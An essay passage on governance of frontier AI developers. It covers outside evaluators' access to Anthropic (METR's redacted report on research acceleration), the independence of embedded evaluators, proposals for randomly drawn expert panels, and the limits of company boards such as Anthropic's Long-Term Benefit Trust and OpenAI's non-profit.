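Anthropic gives outside evaluators three levels of access. Those at the lowest level need the company's approval to publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, started at that level. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. An evaluator in that position has a reason to avoid annoying the company that will decide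 whether to move it up a level.

METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research shows the value and the limits of access. It gave the public an outside estimate of the speed-up, but METR said that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

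McCandlish's second reason concerns the public interest and may be right. But the company was deciding how much evidence about its own risks readers could see, and it also had a commercial reason to make the same redactions. A government agency or a second group of evaluators with access to the full report could check whether each redaction was necessary. McCandlish also said the study began well before the embedded-evaluator programme and was separate from it, so it is not a test of METR's new publication terms.

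Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report that Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own Responsible Scaling Policy. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. An outsider had therefore given the public an assessment before the developer gave its own, which is probably the most useful thing embedded evaluators can do. But neither Cotra nor METR could make Anthropic act on it.

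Working inside a company may also weaken an evaluator's independence. METR's staff have Anthropic laptops and desks, and will get to know the people whose work they assess. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* suggests that such ties can shift people's judgement without their noticing. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks, but those inspectors work for an authority that can order the bank to change. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help keep them independent, but developers worried about trade secrets would probably object.

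### Decisions by outsiders and boards without a stake

Embedded evaluators can report publicly what a developer is doing. A separate panel could then decide whether a framework is adequate, and the Gujarat experiment suggests how to appoint its members. States could accredit a pool of experts from several countries and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. Each decision would go to a panel drawn at random from the pool. Members could not hold shares in a developer, or work for one until several years after serving. No government could fill the panel with its own nationals, which matters because governments also have interests in their national companies.

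Such a panel would have its own biases. Experts who have long called for a treaty might judge the resulting one too favorably, and a panel that would be blamed for a disaster but not credited for useful products might reject every framework. Published criteria and written reasons would make both errors easier to spot. Random selection would also require a much larger pool of experts than exists today, or the same few people would judge every framework.

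A board without a financial stake is a less ambitious remedy, because the decision stays inside the company. One example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees owned no Anthropic shares and were due to gain the power to choose most of the board when the company described it in 2023. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived the flotation, the trustees' independence ultimately depends on the shareholders, whose interests they are supposed to resist.

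OpenAI's history shows that such a conflict can be settled quickly. In November 2023 the board of its controlling non-profit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid. Most of the directors had no stake in the company. Investors pressed for his return, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, many with a financial interest in OpenAI, threatened to leave. Within five days the company agreed to reinstate him. The episode showed that a board can have legal authority over a company and still be unable to use it, but it did not test a decision to withhold a model, because the board had not given safety as its reason and had explained itself badly.

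When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received shares then worth about $130 billion. A safety committee at the foundation can halt the release of a model. The committee's members do not own the shares personally, but the foundation's charitable work depends on the value of those shares, so halting a release to protect the public would come at some cost to their own organisation.

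A company board might be a useful second check, able to keep a system off the market even after an outside panel has approved the framework. It should not be able to declare a framework adequate when the panel has refused to. If the board withholds a system after the panel's approval, the developer should also have to stop high-risk internal use of it. Otherwise, a company could reject a good framework and keep the system for its own use.
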